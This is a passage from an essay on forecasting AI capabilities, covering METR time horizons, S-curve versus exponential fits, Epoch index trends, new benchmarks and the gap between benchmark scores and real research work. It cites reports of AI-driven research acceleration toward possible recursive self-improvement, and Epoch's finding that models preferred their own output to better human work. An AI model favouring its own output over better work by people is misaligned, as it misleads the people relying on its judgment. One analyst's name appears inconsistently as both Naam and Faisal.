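- by the end of 2026, at least one system would match human experts across many industries;
- by the end of 2027, AI would frequently do better than experts on many tasks.

The eight-hour date follows closely from METR's data. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which has to double 1.8 times to reach 8 hours. It would get there in late August 2026 if it doubled every seven months, or in mid-March 2026 if it doubled every four months.

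By METR's usual 50% standard, the prediction came true early, with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The estimate without public tasks falls just short of eight hours, but in May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos and began warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By an 80% standard, the prediction failed, since the same preview had a horizon of only 3 hours 6 minutes. Someone who leaves an AI to work alone for a day would probably want better than even odds of success, so the 80% standard is closer to what most people would take the prediction to mean.

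OpenAI set itself a similar target in autumn 2025, to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met this goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The prediction about experts is harder to judge. Schrittwieser based it on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which professionals from 44 occupations compare AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. On that benchmark, it came true within three months. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that judges rated GPT-5.2's work as good as the expert's or better in about 71% of comparisons. But GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and AI has done worse on less tidy work.

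### The case for a bend

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data supported a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 record-setting systems in METR's original data, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. An S-curve is steepest at its inflection point, and growth slows from then on. Kwa and colleagues had found that their own S-curve put this point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

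Their S-curve also fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential: its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's. With horizons measured in minutes, these errors correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

Ge and colleagues think progress came from two technologies that multiply each other's effects. One is the basic language model, which improved as developers used more data and larger models. The other is the training of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each technology follows its own S-curve, so growth in the second can hide the first levelling off. In their fitted model, the basic technology reached its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. After that, the horizon would level off unless somebody found another breakthrough of the same size.

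They proved a theorem about a simplified version of this idea. If capability is the product of several S-curves that begin at regular intervals, it grows exponentially until the first curve bends. Growth then slows as each further curve flattens, and stops once the last one has levelled off. Capability can therefore grow exponentially for a long time and still be approaching a plateau.

Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible. They acknowledged that their models had more adjustable parameters than METR's and that they had tested the models only on the data used to fit them. They also warned that their comparison of errors wasn't fair, because METR had chosen its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while they had minimised errors in the horizon itself.

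That difference accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose a curve gives 190 minutes for a recent system measured at 173, and 2.7 minutes for an older one measured at 5.4. In squared minutes, the errors are 289 and about 7, so the fit depends almost entirely on the newest systems. On a logarithmic scale, the second error is much larger, because it is a factor of two and the first is only 10%. Ge and colleagues' method therefore gives most weight to 2025, when the horizon rose by fairly equal amounts, while METR's gives equal weight to every doubling since 2019.

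### Why early data can't settle it

An S-curve begins as an exponential. If E is the exponential that matches its early part and K is the ceiling, the S-curve is

y = E / (1 + E/K)

This rearranges to y/E = 1 − y/K, so the S-curve is below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% lower, and at the inflection point, halfway up, it is 50% lower. METR's estimates for individual systems are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so one system's estimate is too imprecise to show a bend even at the inflection point, where growth is steepest. Combining systems helps less than it would if each attempted different tasks.

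The ceiling of an S-curve is even harder to estimate. METR explains that when data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. METR gives this as a reason not to fit S-curves, but it is an equally good reason not to treat a good exponential fit as evidence against a distant ceiling.

The horizons of later systems can show whether the S-curve or the exponential predicts better. Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve has its inflection point around June 2025, when the best horizons were between about 95 and 110 minutes. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so theirs implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. The table compares their curve with a trend that doubles every seven months, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes.

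| System | S-curve | Doubling every seven months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | under 4 hours | 3.7 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | under 4 hours | 7.8 hours | about a working week |

The simple S-curve was clearly wrong by the end of February, since even the lowest plausible value for Opus 4.6 was above its ceiling. METR's December estimate for Opus 4.5 was also above that ceiling, but the interval was too wide to be sure. METR's original exponential was too low as well, and in February it was almost as far off as the S-curve. The two-technology version of the S-curve did no better, because it stayed close to that exponential until July 2026 and then flattened.

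*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the S-curve paper a case of "exponential blindness". It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the day the paper appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". The models did contradict the curve, although METR didn't publish the models' time horizons until two weeks later. The charge of exponential blindness is less convincing, since Ge and colleagues had given a reason to expect the exponential to end.

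Ge and colleagues' explanation is also harder to refute than their curve, because if growth continues, they can say that another breakthrough must have arrived. To test the explanation, someone would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how often to expect one. Ge and colleagues left that to people who know the field better.

### A straight line that worked

Linear projection would have predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index well for most of the past two years. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the approach of Ho and colleagues. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Over the same period, METR's time horizon doubled every few months. A forecaster who projected both measures linearly would have been roughly right about the index but far too low on the horizon, even though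 both measure the same systems.

Scores have since risen faster than the trend. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161 in June 2026, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 167 by early November. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, half a year ahead of that pace, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later. GPT-6 Astra had already reached 169 in September, so the faster rise wasn't due to a single unusual model.

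METR has found signs of acceleration inside Anthropic. It estimated that scores on the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). For capabilities more broadly, the estimate was about twice as fast, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

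If the acceleration lasts, forecasts that continue the old 14 points a year will start to be too low, just as forecasts that continue a seven-month doubling through 2026 would be. A logarithmic scale, or an index that behaves like one, makes a steady growth rate easy to extend but does not show when the rate is about to change.

### Benchmarks that start near zero

Erdil's warning about scores that start near zero applies to constant-growth forecasts as well as linear ones, and two recent benchmarks support it. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues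 introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Best score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% for OpenAI's o3 (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% |

The ARC-AGI scores come from ARC Prize's results and Mowshowitz's reviews of the November models, and the 41.3% comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. On ARC-AGI-3, the set-up affects the score almost as much as the model does. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had already reported 99.9% for the earlier model. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, pointed out that OpenAI's chart compared this result with those of older models tested without the same help. The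 rise from under 1% to 79% was on the standard set-up, so it doesn't depend on that advantage.

A forecaster who assumed in March that ARC-AGI-3 scores would stay where they were, or rise by a point or so with each release, would have been badly wrong. Designers tend to build new benchmarks from tasks that current systems fail, so low scores at launch reflect that choice more than how long AI will need to improve. The history of similar tests was a better guide. ARC-AGI-2, for example, had also started with scores of a few per cent.

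Once a benchmark has two well-separated scores, the forecast again depends on the choice of scale. The Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year. If it gains the same number of points over the next period of the same length, it will reach 80%. If it grows by the same factor, it will reach 682%, which is impossible. If the ratio of successes to failures grows by the same factor, as on an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, it will reach 95%. These projections are illustrations, and the third assumes that AI can eventually do every project in the set. All three also depend on a single leap, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21% in Anthropic's own table, half of Fable 5.2's score of 41.3%.

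### Forecasts that came out early

People have also made the opposite mistake, most often by turning a trend in what AI can do into a date by which everyone will be using it. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, software does well on many narrow tests of reading scans, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Two predictions about self-driving cars also missed their dates. In 2016, John Zimmer of the ride-hailing company Lyft expected them to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and in 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the following year.

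These cases are as hand-picked as the famous underestimates, but the forecasters made the same mistake in each. They saw systems that worked most of the time and underestimated how long it would take to make them work nearly always and do the whole job, not just its most visible part. Organisations are also slow to adopt systems that already work.

METR's formula gives an idea of how much reliability can cost. The horizon at a success rate p is

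h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, which is typical of METR's original data. Then the 99% horizon is about 1/207 of it. A system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could do 8-hour tasks with 80% reliability, but only 12-minute tasks with 99%. To reach 40 hours at 99%, its horizon would have to double 7.7 more times, which takes about two and a half years at one doubling every four months and four and a half at one every seven. Since AI systems sometimes fail even very easy tasks, the real wait could be longer. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks.

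Trends also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to software, self-driving and other areas, and found that Tesla's driving software had improved much more slowly than AI had at programming. A forecaster who used one field's growth rate to predict another's would have been wrong by years.

Some capability forecasts have also been too high, usually because the forecaster expected growth to keep speeding up. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that a curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model would come close in time. None did, and even the Mythos preview was below four hours in May 2026. But its 80% horizon was more than seven times that of GPT-5, nine months earlier. Anyone who had taken GPT-5 as a sign that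 progress was stalling would have been further off than the scenario.

### Test results and real work

The largest gap now is between AI's performance on benchmarks and its performance on the work people give it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours, about a thirteenth of the horizon of one working week that METR found on its own tasks.

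In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such figures that forecasters have been extrapolating the wrong thing. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google and looks at horizons at an 80% success rate. Faisal gives his estimates of the real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Horizons calculated from the same models' scores on the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

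The gap is a factor of about 13 at a 50% success rate and far larger at 80%, because short pieces of real work can fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as vague instructions. Some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam answers in an addendum. The slow growth is also hard to interpret, because researchers are likely to give agents harder and vaguer work as the agents improve, which could keep the success rate flat. Even so, OpenAI's 46% is a better guide than METR's original trend to how much of a researcher's job AI will do next year.

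METR tried to measure this kind of work directly in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train AI on problems with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, but not on choosing a good research question. Faisal reports that METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design a year earlier, but now rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are still too few tasks of this type to fit a trend.

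Epoch AI reached a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff had done and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

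Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, but on these tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Even an accurate forecast of the index would not have predicted that difference. The test covers one organisation's research, and its own staff set the standard, so other employers might find the models more or less useful. The results also give two very different starting points for a projection. All six models score zero on the number of tasks that met the standard, much as AI systems scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, but the best model's average grade is less than a fifth below the standard.
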